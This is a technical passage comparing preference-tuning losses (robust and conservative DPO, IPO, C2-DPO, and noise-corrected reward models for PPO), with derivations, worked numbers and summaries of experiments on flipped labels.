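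Robust DPO's linear term has the opposite sign from conservative DPO's. At ε = 0.1, conservative DPO adds 0.1 to the loss for each unit of z, while robust DPO subtracts 0.125. On a pair with one label, L(z) approaches zero as the margin grows but −kz keeps falling, so the loss has no lower bound. At the same ε, it is −0.62 at z = 5 and −6.25 at z = 50.

Ordinary DPO has no finite minimum on such a pair either, but its weight shrinks towards zero as z grows, whereas the robust weight, σ(−z) + k, stays above k. If each training step moved z by the pair's weight, going from z = 5 to z = 10 would take about 21,900 steps under DPO and about 40 under robust DPO at ε = 0.1. If the single label is wrong, the margin grows just as fast in the wrong direction.

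### Forward and backward correction

Both losses are two-class cases of methods for training classifiers on noisy labels. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes the noise with a matrix T, whose entries are the probabilities that one class turns into another. For preferences, T has 1 − ε on the diagonal and ε elsewhere. Forward correction applies T to the model's predictions and compares the result with the noisy labels, which gives the mixture-likelihood loss. Backward correction applies the inverse of T to the losses for the possible labels, which gives robust DPO.

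The two-class backward formula comes from *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues. Nagarajan Natarajan also co-wrote the robust DPO paper. The formula allows a different error rate for each class and reduces to R(z) when the rates are equal. The 2013 paper also shows that the corrected loss stays convex if the original loss has the same curvature for both labels, as the logistic loss does.

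Backward correction has the stronger theoretical guarantee. Patrini and colleagues prove that its average equals the clean loss whatever the model predicts. They prove only that forward correction has the same best model as training on clean data, provided the network is flexible enough to represent it. Yet forward correction usually did better in their experiments. They trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, after switching 20% of the labels, spread evenly across the other classes. In one run of each method, accuracy was 86.6% with no correction, 87.7% with forward correction and 83.0% with backward correction.

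Their test closest to preference data classified film reviews as positive or negative, with 10% of the labels flipped. With a simple network, both corrections raised accuracy from 84.6% to 85.3%. With a recurrent network, the uncorrected loss scored 85.2%, forward correction 85.0% and backward correction 84.3%. At this error rate, neither correction made a clear difference to accuracy in the two-class problem.

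Patrini and colleagues doubt that the gap between the corrections is statistical, since both are optimal with unlimited data. They suspect that inverting T causes numerical problems or that the loss has become harder to optimise. Inverting a two-by-two matrix is trivial unless ε is close to one half, so the shape of the loss is the more plausible concern for robust DPO. Their experiment with the "unhinged" loss is also relevant, because that loss is a straight line in the model's score and robust DPO approaches such a line at large margins. Training with the unhinged loss alone either failed to converge or, with stronger regularisation, converged to very poor solutions. They could use it only after adding a layer that normalised the network's outputs.

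*SIGUA* (2018) identifies the same weakness in backward correction. In a flexible network, the corrected loss can go negative, although the clean loss it estimates cannot, and the model overfits. One remedy is to stop learning from an example once its corrected loss drops below zero. For robust DPO at ε = 0.1, that would happen at z ≈ 1.55, or σ(z) ≈ 0.82. This would restore a finite stopping point, lower than conservative DPO's 0.90, but the corrected loss would no longer equal the clean loss on average. *SIGUA* also proposes a more aggressive version that reverses the gradient on those examples, which in robust DPO would narrow the margin again.

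*Label Noise* (2023) argues that forward correction can overfit too, and proposes a lower bound on the training loss. Noisy labels are partly unpredictable, so a loss that is too low must come from memorisation. If every clean preference is certain and ε is 0.1, a model that is certain of the right answer on every pair has an average mixture-likelihood loss of 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325. A model that has memorised every label, right or wrong, has a loss of 0.105, so a training loss well below 0.325 is a warning sign. For robust DPO, the corresponding warning sign is an average training loss below zero.

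*An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (2020) reports that its optimal smoothing rule is equivalent to forward correction, and suggests that both improve generalisation in the same way. Conservative DPO with one ε for every pair is not equivalent to forward correction, because only the conservative loss is minimised at a finite reward margin when a pair has a single label.

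### One formula for three losses

DPO, conservative DPO and robust DPO differ only in their linear terms, so a single formula covers them:

−(s/2)·z + log(2cosh(z/2)).

Here cosh(t) is (e^t + e^(−t))/2. The second term has the same value at z and −z, so reversing a label changes only the first. How strongly the label counts depends on s, which is 1 − 2ε for conservative DPO, 1 for DPO and 1/(1 − 2ε) for robust DPO, or 0.8, 1 and 1.25 at ε = 0.1. Patrini and colleagues prove a more general version for networks built from piecewise-linear units, in which backward correction changes the linear part of the loss but does not change its curvature.

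Setting the slope to zero gives the target

σ(z) = (1 + s)/2.

For s = 0.8, the target is 0.90, the same as in conservative DPO. For s = 1, it is 1, which no finite margin reaches. For s = 1.25, it is 1.125, which isn't a probability. On a pair with one label, only s below 1 gives a target that a finite margin can reach.

A target of 1.125 for the recorded ordering leaves −0.125 for the reverse, so robust DPO amounts to label smoothing with a negative amount. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, study negative smoothing in general. Suppose that smoothing by α would give the best model on clean labels, in the convention where conservative DPO smooths by ε. They prove that the best smoothing on noisy labels is then

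(α − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

Random flips already smooth the labels by ε on average, so the formula gives the amount of smoothing still to add or, if negative, to remove. With α = 0.15 and an error rate of 10%, the best smoothing is still positive, at 0.0625. With α = 0 it is −k, which is robust DPO. Robust DPO is therefore the right correction when clean labels would need no smoothing. That condition is doubtful for preference data with one label per pair, because the DPO margin grows without limit even if every label is correct.

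In tests on small classification datasets, Wei and colleagues found that positive smoothing tended to work best at low label error rates and negative smoothing at high ones. They warned that with limited data, negative smoothing can make a model confident in wrong predictions. They started with the ordinary loss and switched to negative smoothing later, because networks tend to learn the clean examples first. In preference tuning, the same schedule would push margins up harder when they are already large.

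The formula also shows that removing the bias makes the slope of the loss vary more. When a fraction ε of labels flip at random, the slope on a pair has a standard deviation of s·√(ε(1 − ε)). At ε = 0.1 this is 0.24 for conservative DPO, 0.30 for DPO and 0.375 for robust DPO, a modest difference. At ε = 0.4 the figures are 0.10, 0.49 and 2.45. Robust DPO therefore needs many more pairs to average out the errors when labels are very noisy.

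### What happens to a pair the model disputes

The next table gives the gradient weights at ε = 0.1. A positive weight pushes the model towards the recorded label. The model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.7% at z = −5 and 99.3% at z = 5. The last column gives the total for ten similar pairs on which the model is confidently right, nine with correct labels and one with a reversed label. This total is nine times the weight at z = 5 minus the weight at z = −5, so a positive value widens the margin in the right direction.

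| Loss | z = −5 | z = 0 | z = 5 | Net push from ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.993 | 0.500 | 0.007 | −0.933 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.893 | 0.400 | −0.093 | −1.733 |
| Robust DPO | 1.118 | 0.625 | 0.132 | +0.067 |
| Mixture likelihood | 0.050 | 0.400 | 0.006 | +0.003 |

Robust DPO pushes hardest towards the disputed label, so a single wrong label does more damage under it than under any of the other losses. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that it moves the model more aggressively in the wrong direction when a label has flipped. But the nine correct labels, with a weight of 0.132 each, just outweigh the reversed one. The net push, shown in the last column, is 0.067, the same as ten correctly labelled pairs would produce under ordinary DPO.

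At z = 5, one reversed label outweighs nine correct ones under DPO, because the correct ones have almost no weight left. This pulls the margin back towards the point where σ(z) = 0.90, the share of correct labels. Conservative DPO pulls the margin down harder, since even correct labels push it down. Like robust DPO, the mixture-likelihood loss pushes the margin up slightly, but it does so by nearly ignoring the reversed label.

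Both corrections give a reversed label at −z the same weight relative to a correct one at z. At z = 5 the reversed label gets about 8.5 times the weight, compared with 148 times under DPO. But robust DPO's weights are 22 times larger than those of the mixture-likelihood loss at that margin, so at large margins it keeps changing the model long after the mixture-likelihood loss has almost stopped.

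Under robust DPO, the wrong label's effect cancels only if the nine correct labels act on the same parameters. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) analyses this dependence for classifiers that can memorise their training data. Loss correction very probably improves on memorising the noisy labels when an example appears many times or has many similar examples in the data, but there is a non-negligible chance that it does worse on a rare example. The analysis also identifies cases where label smoothing could outperform loss correction, even though loss correction uses the noise rates explicitly. A preference dataset probably contains both common requests covered by many pairs and unusual prompts with a single label and no similar pairs.

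Even repeated labels don't guarantee a finite margin. With ε = 0.1, the average robust loss on a pair has a finite minimum only if the share of labels favouring one response lies strictly between 0.1 and 0.9. When the right answer is obvious and ten annotators each err 10% of the time, at least nine of them choose it in about 74% of cases, and the loss then keeps falling as the margin grows. An unbounded margin is correct for an obvious pair, because its clean preference is certain. But the margin is also unbounded if nine out of ten annotators agree by chance on a closer call.

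### The error bound

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the parameters learned by robust DPO approach the optimal ones as the data grow. With d parameters and n preference pairs, the error is of order

(1/(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n).

Setting ε to zero gives the bound for DPO on clean labels, so the flips multiply the error bound by 1/(1 − 2ε). To reach the same accuracy, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO would need without noise. This is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, four times at 25% and 25 times at 40%.

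The result assumes, among other things, that ε is known and constant and that clean preferences follow Bradley-Terry. The bound on parameter error also limits how far the trained model's average reward falls short of the optimum, but the proof covers only log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of a response is a linear function of fixed features plus a normalising term. An example is a language model in which training changes only the last layer. For full neural networks, part of the bound on parameter error doesn't vanish however much data there is.

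The reward bound also requires good coverage, meaning the reference model's responses vary in every direction of the feature space. If the reference model never produces a certain kind of response, the preference data contain no information about its quality, and correcting for label noise can't add that information. The bound is also a weak numerical guarantee for large models, since √(d/n) is 100 with a billion trainable parameters (d) and 100,000 pairs (n).

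The theorem doesn't settle the question of late instability, because its proof covers only models whose parameters stay within a fixed distance of zero and whose scores stay below a fixed limit. These bounds also cap the scaled margin. Since the assumptions already rule out unlimited growth of the margin, the theorem can't show that robust DPO prevents it. The variance bound in the same paper has the same limitation, because the variance of the robust loss grows with the square of z.

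The full error bound depends heavily on the size of the cap because it contains a factor 1/γ, where γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the allowed range of the margin z. If z can lie anywhere between −5 and 5, 1/γ is about 150. Doubling the range to ±10 raises it to about 22,000. This multiplies the error bound by nearly 150, whereas a label error rate of 10% multiplies it by only 1.25.

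The best reply is that real training runs are bounded, because developers stop after a finite number of small steps, and limited capacity and shared parameters keep the model from widening every margin independently. Under those conditions, correct labels counteract wrong ones, and the averaging argument holds at least roughly. In Chowdhury and colleagues' test with flipped labels, the reward under robust DPO did not decline over 1,000 steps.

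This is a reasonable defence of short runs, but the training schedule then provides the stability that the loss lacks. Shared parameters also protect robust DPO less than they protect DPO. In the linear approximation that Sasaki and Sato study, DPO margins stay finite unless some change to the parameters satisfies every label. Robust DPO margins stay finite only if every direction of change puts more than a share ε of the total absolute margin on pairs ordered against their labels. A model that has learned all the clean preferences and none of the errors disagrees with about a share ε of the labels, which puts it at the threshold. If it then memorises even a few of the wrong labels, its disagreement can fall below ε, and robust DPO then rewards larger margins without limit.

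## How the conservative loss compares with IPO

Robust DPO and the mixture-likelihood loss correct for wrong labels, but neither sets a finite margin for a pair with a single label. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) sets one, and its derivation doesn't involve annotator errors. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* because DPO can ignore the reference model even when every label is correct.

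### When preferences are certain, the penalty stops working

Azar and colleagues start from a general objective:

maximise (average of Ψ(p)) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here p is the probability that annotators prefer the model's response to one drawn from the distribution that produced the dataset. Ψ is any function that never decreases, and τ sets the strength of the KL penalty, as β does in DPO. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and Ψ(p) is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), this objective has the same optimal policy as DPO.

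Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a preference probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.4 to them, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3. If annotators always prefer y⁺ to y⁻, the log-odds are infinite, and the best model gives y⁻ a probability of zero however large τ is.

Few real preferences are certain, but a small sample of labels often makes them look certain, and a single label always does. If 80% of annotators would prefer y⁺, three annotators will all choose it about half the time. Azar and colleagues think that DPO, which trains no separate reward model, is more exposed to this problem than methods that do, because regularisation keeps a reward model from reaching the infinite rewards that would fit such labels perfectly.

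### Deriving the squared loss

IPO replaces the log-odds with the probability itself, so Ψ(p) = p. The model then earns the average rate at which its responses beat the rivals, and a response can never earn more than 1. Let w(y) be the win rate of response y. The best model is the reference model reweighted by exp(w(y)/τ), which means that its margin on any pair is

h = (w(y⁺) − w(y⁻))/τ.

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so this margin can't exceed 1/τ.

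A loss that penalises the squared distance from this margin would need the win rates, which nobody knows. Azar and colleagues prove that a single label can stand in for their difference, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and that the substitution changes the average loss only by a constant. The proof requires that both responses in a pair be independent draws from the same distribution. Each recorded pair then supplies two terms, one for each order of the responses, and their average is

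½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + a constant.

Dropping the constant leaves the IPO loss, (h − 1/(2τ))². On a pair with a single label, it is smallest at h = 1/(2τ), which is 5 when τ = 0.1.

Papers scale the loss differently, so a coefficient of 0.1 can set different targets for h. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the formula above with β in place of τ. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses (βh − 1)², which has its minimum at h = 10 when β = 0.1. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, the margin already contains β, so the loss is (βh − 1/(2β))² and the target is h = 50 for the same β. Anyone copying a coefficient from one paper into another's code should first work out the target.

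### The bandit examples

Azar and colleagues illustrate the difference with problems that have no prompts and only a few possible responses. The simplest has two responses, a uniform reference model and annotators who always prefer y₁. DPO converges to a model that always produces y₁. Under IPO, the probability of y₁ is σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.993 at τ = 0.1, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.51 at τ = 10.

They then trained on sampled preferences among three responses, with one comparison per pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. The model had one free parameter per response. They trained it for 18,000 steps with each loss and repeated every run with ten random seeds. DPO ended up producing only a at every τ they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference model as τ grew.

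The three pairs in this example share parameters, and no model can reach IPO's target margin of 1/(2τ) on all of them, because the margin between a and c is the sum of the other two. At τ = 0.1, the target is 5, and IPO gives margins of 3.3, 3.3 and 6.7. The resulting model produces a about 96% of the time. Conservative DPO with ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1 also has a finite solution, but its margin between a and b is about 16. Its model would produce b only about once in twelve million attempts, which in practice is as deterministic as the DPO result that IPO was meant to prevent.

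Two further examples are less convincing. One is meant to show that DPO drives the probability of a response to zero if it never wins a comparison. But in the printed dataset, a and b beat each other once and c is in no comparison. Both losses would leave a uniform model unchanged on those data, so the dataset is probably a misprint. The other example has four responses with partly circular preferences. Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1, DPO favours a response that beats one rival 99% of the time, while IPO favours one that beats every rival 75% of the time. But if all pairs are equally common, the minimum of the DPO loss ranks responses by their total wins, as IPO does, and the printed probabilities put the same response first under both. The shape of the loss alone therefore can't explain the reported difference.

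### Two finite targets

IPO and conservative DPO both have finite targets, but the targets are far apart at the same nominal settings. With β = τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the target is h = 5 for IPO and h = 22.0 for conservative DPO. The IPO target changes the odds between the two responses by a factor of 148, compared with 3.5 billion for conservative DPO. With β = τ, the targets coincide when log((1 − ε)/ε) equals one half, or ε ≈ 0.38. A developer who keeps ε at 0.1 can reach the IPO target by raising β to about 0.44.

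Even when conservative DPO and IPO have the same target margin, their losses treat margins far from it differently. The next table gives the pull towards the recorded label as a multiple of the pull at the start of training. Conservative DPO uses ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1. The first IPO column uses τ ≈ 0.023, which gives the same target, and the second uses τ = 0.1.

| h | Conservative DPO, target 22.0 | IPO, target 22.0 | IPO, target 5 |
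|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 2.23 | 3.28 | 11 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0 |
| 22.0 | 0 | 0 | −3.4 |
| 50 | −0.23 | −1.28 | −9 |
| 100 | −0.25 | −3.55 | −19 |

When a pair's margin exceeds the target, IPO pulls it back in proportion to the overshoot. Under conservative DPO, the pull levels off at a weight of −ε, a quarter of its initial strength here, so a pair at h = 100 moves back toward the target hardly any faster than one at h = 50. IPO is therefore much better at holding margins near the target when updates from other pairs push them past it.

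The same property makes IPO more sensitive to a label that the model strongly contradicts. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proves that a reversed pair can have unbounded influence on IPO, whereas its weight under conservative DPO never exceeds 1 − ε. The proof concerns extreme margins, which IPO discourages. If the model has reached the target on correctly labelled pairs, a similar pair with a reversed label has a margin of minus the target, and both losses give it exactly twice the weight it had at the start of training. IPO reacts more strongly to wrong labels only when margins are well beyond the target.

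### Random flips act like a larger τ

Suppose the clean preference is certain and labels flip at rate ε. Writing T for the target 1/(2τ), the average IPO loss is

(1 − ε)(h − T)² + ε(h + T)² = (h − (1 − 2ε)T)² + a constant.

Label flips at rate ε multiply IPO's target by 1 − 2ε, which has the same effect as raising τ to τ/(1 − 2ε). At τ = 0.1, a 10% error rate lowers the target from 5 to 4, the same as raising τ to 0.125. A 40% error rate lowers it to 1.

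Liang and colleagues derive this minimum to show that IPO isn't noise-tolerant, by which they mean that flips move the minimum of its loss. When only a share p of clean labels favours y⁺, the IPO margin is (2p − 1)/(2τ), and flips multiply this by 1 − 2ε too. The failure is mild because every margin shrinks by the same factor, which preserves the order of the responses and the ratios between their margins. The identity also holds for any model and at every stage of training, because it concerns the whole loss and not just its minimum. On average, then, IPO on noisy labels trains like IPO on clean labels with a larger τ.

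Noise tolerance in this strict sense has a drawback. Liang and colleagues add a term to the DPO loss equal to σ(−z), the probability the model gives to the rejected response being better. On its own, this term has the same minimum with or without flipped labels, but only because that minimum turns every preference above one half into certainty, so a 60% preference and a 99% preference would give the same result.

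The IPO identity describes averages, so a flexible model can still memorise a reversed label, as it can under conservative DPO. Under IPO with τ = 0.1, the model fits that label by reaching a margin of −5.

The same algebra covers deliberate corrections. Conservative IPO, which *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* includes in its comparisons, lowers the target to (1 − 2ε)/(2τ). Mixing the IPO losses for the recorded and the reversed label, as conservative DPO does with the DPO loss, gives the same result. A debiased IPO follows from the requirement behind robust DPO, that the average over flips equal the clean loss:

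[(1 − ε)(h − T)² − ε(h + T)²] / (1 − 2ε) = (h − T/(1 − 2ε))² + a constant.

The table shows all three versions at τ = 0.1 with ε set correctly to 0.1.

| Loss | Target on one recorded label | Target averaged over flips | Plain IPO with the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 5 | 4 | τ = 0.1 |
| Conservative IPO | 4 | 3.2 | τ = 0.125 |
| Debiased IPO | 6.25 | 5 | τ = 0.08 |

Conservative IPO is plain IPO with τ divided by 1 − 2ε, and debiased IPO is plain IPO with τ multiplied by 1 − 2ε. The losses match on every pair apart from additive constants, so with a squared loss, assuming an error rate only changes the strength of the regularisation. For example, a developer who has tried plain IPO with τ = 0.08, 0.1 and 0.125 has already tried both corrections to τ = 0.1 for ε = 0.1. Debiasing removes the finite target in DPO but not in IPO.

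This holds only while ε is the same for every pair. If some labels are more reliable than others, each pair needs its own factor, which a single τ can't provide. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that conservative and robust DPO treat every comparison alike, and lists newer methods that don't.

### Why the logistic loss is different

Assuming that some labels are wrong adds a term proportional to the margin to both the DPO and IPO losses. IPO's loss is a parabola, so the term moves its minimum without changing its shape. DPO's loss is a logistic curve, which the term tilts in a way that no change in β can reproduce. On a pair with a single label, conservative DPO has a finite target margin, while ordinary DPO has none at any β.

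With many labels per pair, the DPO margins are finite, but flipped labels don't shrink them all by the same factor. In the earlier example with 10% of labels flipped, the DPO margin for a 60% preference keeps about 80% of its size, as it would under IPO, but the margin for a 90% preference keeps only 69%. Because flips shrink the DPO margins for strong preferences more than for weak ones, a single change in β can't restore them all.

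*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* proposes multiplying the margin inside the DPO loss by 1 − 2ε, with a separate ε for each pair. If ε is constant, this is ordinary DPO with a smaller β, and the margin can again grow without limit.

Close to the reference model, the logistic loss does behave like IPO. Tang and colleagues write a whole family of losses as f(βh), where f is a convex function, and expand it for small margins:

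f(βh) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)βh + ½f″(0)β²h².

Near the start of training, when the margin h is close to 0, every smooth loss in the family is approximately a parabola. Its linear term widens the margin and its squared term limits the widening, so the minimum is at h = |f′(0)|/(f″(0)β). Ordinary DPO has f′(0) = −½ and f″(0) = ¼, which puts the minimum at 2/β, or 20 at β = 0.1. Conservative DPO changes f′(0) to −(½ − ε), which moves the minimum to 2(1 − 2ε)/β. Robust DPO moves it to 2/((1 − 2ε)β). At this stage, the corrections therefore act on β just as their IPO counterparts act on τ.

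How closely the conservative loss matches IPO depends on the assumed error rate, ε. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.4, the approximate target for conservative DPO is 4 and the true target is 4.05, so the loss is practically IPO with τ = 0.125. At ε = 0.1, the approximate target is 16 and the true one is 22.0. As ε approaches zero, the approximate target approaches 20 while the true one grows without limit. Conservative DPO therefore lies between the two methods, closer to IPO when ε is high and closer to ordinary DPO when it is low.

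### What the shape of the loss changes

Tang and colleagues sort losses by their behaviour at large margins. The logistic loss keeps widening the margin with ever smaller updates, while IPO's squared loss narrows it. They conclude that the squared loss regularises more strongly at the same β, so DPO needs a larger β to stay as close to the reference model. Conservative DPO, which they don't discuss, would belong with the squared loss because its slope also changes sign.

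Tang and colleagues' analysis also shows why a finite target for h doesn't cap drift from the reference model. The squared term in the expansion penalises h² on pairs in the dataset, whereas the KL divergence has the same gradient as the average of ½h² over pairs sampled from the model being trained. The two penalties can differ once the model produces text unlike the dataset. In a toy example with mixtures of bell curves, they found minima of the dataset penalty far from the reference model. On a summarisation task, the two penalties were correlated at large β, but less so at small β, where margins grew quickly.

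In their experiments, the choice of loss mattered less than β. They relabelled the summarisation data with an 11-billion-parameter preference model and used the same model to judge the results. All the losses, including IPO, reached similar peak quality at a similar KL divergence and declined beyond it. IPO's squared loss peaked at a β of about 1, and most of the others at about 10. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) uses IPO for its experiments and relies on this similarity to argue that its conclusions should carry over, to some extent, to other losses.

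Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) make a stronger case for the squared loss in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*. They bound the KL divergence between the trained model and the best model for a given loss, and the bound gets worse as the loss gets flatter. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, but the curvature of the logistic loss shrinks exponentially as margins grow, so a model can be far from the best one and still have nearly the lowest loss.

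The comparison isn't entirely fair, because each loss has its own best model. The squared loss fits preferences whose probability is a linear function of the reward difference, which Agarwal and colleagues concede is less realistic than Bradley-Terry. Its best model is therefore a worse target, and a tight bound on the distance to that model may not be an advantage.

They also trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, and used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to judge its summaries against those of the initial model. DPO's performance peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. IPO's improved at a similar rate at first and stayed stable. By the end, the average margin was about 73 under DPO and 5 under IPO. The curvature of the loss with respect to the scaled margin had fallen to 0.00066 under DPO and was still 2 under IPO.

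These results are compatible with Tang and colleagues' if the choice of loss has little effect on the best checkpoint but greatly affects how long training can safely continue. The range of β may also matter. Agarwal and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 1 and reported DPO at 0.1, where it performed best, whereas most losses in Tang and colleagues' experiment performed best at around 10.

Agarwal and colleagues didn't test conservative DPO, but their theory suggests it would share much of IPO's advantage. The conservative loss adds a linear term to the DPO loss, so both have the same curvature at any given margin. But the conservative loss also has a finite target, which keeps the scaled margin where the logistic loss is still curved. At that target the curvature is ε(1 − ε), or 0.09 at ε = 0.1, about 136 times the curvature at the end of their DPO run. Because this benefit comes from the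 finite target, it would exist even if every label were correct.

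## Label-noise corrections in PPO-style training

Conservative DPO and IPO limit how far training moves the probabilities of two stored responses apart. PPO-style training also uses text that the model writes during training, and its KL penalty applies to that text. The two approaches are easy to confuse because DPO and PPO-style training share an ideal solution, the conservative loss can train PPO's reward model, and PPO's clipping rule, like the conservative loss, stops encouraging a change once it is large enough. Of these, only training the reward model with the conservative loss addresses wrong labels.

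### One optimum, two objectives

DPO and PPO-style training start from the same objective, reward minus a KL penalty. In PPO-style training, the penalty applies to whatever the model generates as it trains, but the DPO loss includes only the two responses in each preference pair.

Asadi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *C2-DPO*, show how little of the original penalty the DPO loss needs. They restrict the penalty to S, the set of responses in the dataset for a given prompt:

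maximise (average reward of the model's responses) − β · (sum over y in S of π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))).

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, an earlier version of the same work, prove that for any two responses in S the best model still satisfies

βh = r(y⁺) − r(y⁻).

This equation turns the Bradley-Terry model into the DPO loss. The loss therefore follows just as well from an objective that does not penalize responses outside the dataset.

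The two objectives have very different solutions. Let r̂ be the highest reward of any response outside S. Under the restricted penalty, a response in S normally ends up with probability

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp((r(y) − r̂)/β − 1),

and all the remaining probability goes to the unseen response with reward r̂, however unlikely it was under the reference model. (The exception is when the responses in S have such high rewards that they take all the probability.) A response in the dataset gains probability only if its reward exceeds r̂ by more than β. Suppose β = 0.1, the chosen response's reward is 0.5 below r̂ and the rejected one's is 1 below. The chosen response falls to 0.25% of its reference probability and the rejected one to 0.0017%. The margin h between them is 5, exactly what Bradley-Terry requires, although both have almost disappeared.

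Part of this effect comes from the restricted penalty. Unlike a full KL divergence, the restricted sum can be negative, so the objective rewards pushing a response somewhat below its reference probability. Even if every response had the same reward, the solution would cut each response in the dataset to 1/e of its reference probability, or about 37%. DPO has no such tendency, because if annotators split evenly on a pair, its loss is lowest at h = 0, where training starts. The analysis shows what the DPO loss permits, but it doesn't predict the outcome of a particular run. Asadi and colleagues say they don't have a clear picture of which unseen responses gain the lost probability.

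The conservative loss permits the same collapse, because its target fixes only the ratio between the two probabilities. Asadi and colleagues give an example with ε = 1/11, β = 1 and reference probabilities of 0.02 for the chosen response and 0.01 for the rejected one. At the target, the chosen response is 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 meet this condition, but so do 0.001 and 0.00005. Their paper gives the last figure as 0.0002, apparently by mistake. Asadi and colleagues credit conservative DPO, like IPO, with solving the problem of the vanishing KL penalty, but this is true only of the margin between the two responses.

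Their remedy is a second condition on each pair:

φ(π(y⁺)) + φ(π(y⁻)) = φ(π₀(y⁺)) + φ(π₀(y⁻)).

If φ is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing, the two probabilities can't move in the same direction. Combined with a finite target, the condition guarantees that the chosen response gains probability and the rejected one loses it. With φ as the logarithm, the product of the two probabilities stays constant, and the example ends at 0.063 and 0.0032. With φ(x) = x, their sum stays constant, and the example ends at 0.029 and 0.0014.

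In training, they add a penalty for violating the condition, with a coefficient of 0.0002, rather than enforcing it exactly. For the invented pair in the first section, the squared logarithmic penalty would be 0.04 in the "later" row and 1.2 in the "much later" row, where the DPO loss is only 0.0067. The penalty therefore matters mostly late in training, after both responses have become much less likely.

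They tested four versions, pairing each of the two functions with a squared and an absolute penalty. They trained Zephyr-7B-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback Binarized, which has 64,000 prompts with two responses each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared the outputs with DPO's on 200 held-out prompts. Averaged over ten random seeds, all four versions beat DPO, and the logarithmic ones did best. The method also beat DPO on a 13-billion-parameter Olmo model and in summarising Reddit posts.

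These tests used ordinary preference data, so they don't show how well the method works when labels are wrong. In principle, it could make an individual wrong label more harmful. Under plain DPO, a reversed label raises the probability of the worse response relative to the better one, but both may become less likely. The extra condition requires the worse response to become more likely. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* proposes a method with a similar risk. It requires a minimum margin for every pair and corrects most strongly where the reference model's ranking contradicts the label, and mislabelled pairs are likely to be among these. The method doesn't soften labels, although its name includes the word "conservative".

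### The same losses in the reward model

The usual reward-model loss has the same form as the DPO loss, with the reward gap Δr = r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) replacing the scaled margin z, so both noise corrections apply to it too. The conservative version adds εΔr to the loss, which gives the reward gap the same finite target that conservative DPO sets for z. The robust version subtracts kΔr, with k = ε/(1 − 2ε) as before. Chowdhury and colleagues call PPO training with these reward models conservative PPO and robust PPO.

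If PPO found the exact optimum, a reward gap of Δr would produce a margin of Δr/β in the language model, as in DPO. But PPO also uses the reward model to score text that no annotator has seen. A correction that helps the reward model generalise better improves its scores on all of that text. Errors the reward model has memorised can also spread to similar responses, which the language model then learns to write.

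Smoothing also shrinks the reward gaps, which acts partly like a larger β, as in DPO. Much of that effect disappears if the PPO code rescales rewards to a fixed spread.

Annotators sometimes rank several responses instead of comparing two. Chowdhury and colleagues extend the robust loss to this case. If there are N possible rankings and a wrong one is equally likely to be any of the other N − 1, the corrected loss is

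The corrected loss is [(N − 1 − ε) · (loss on the recorded ranking) − ε · (sum of the losses on all other rankings)] / [(1 − ε)N − 1], where N is the number of possible rankings and ε is the probability that the recorded ranking is wrong.

With two responses, N is 2 and this is the pairwise formula. With four responses there are 24 rankings, and the formula treats a complete reversal as being as likely as a swap between two neighbours. Annotators probably swap neighbours far more often.

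### PPO on reviews with flipped labels

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the corrected reward models on a task where a separate sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. A GPT-2 Large model, already fine-tuned on IMDb film reviews, had to continue the first 20 tokens of a review with positive sentiment. The model wrote four continuations for each opening, which made six pairs. The researchers kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, used 10,000 of them for training and flipped each label with probability 0.4. They trained each reward model for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs, about 1.6 passes through the data, and then ran PPO for one pass.

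| Training labels | Reward model | Mean true reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ordinary | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| 40% flipped | Ordinary | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| 40% flipped | Conservative | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| 40% flipped | Robust | 0.94 | 0.23 |

The standard deviations are almost exactly what they would be if every review scored either 0 or 1, so each mean is roughly the share of positive reviews. On that reading, the share of failures falls from 22% with the ordinary reward model to 13% with the conservative one and 6% with the robust one. This also implies that the standard deviations measure variation between reviews, not between training runs.

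Smoothing raised the score here but not in the DPO runs on the same data, where conservative DPO finished at 0.83 and ordinary DPO at 0.88. The paper's main text doesn't explain why.

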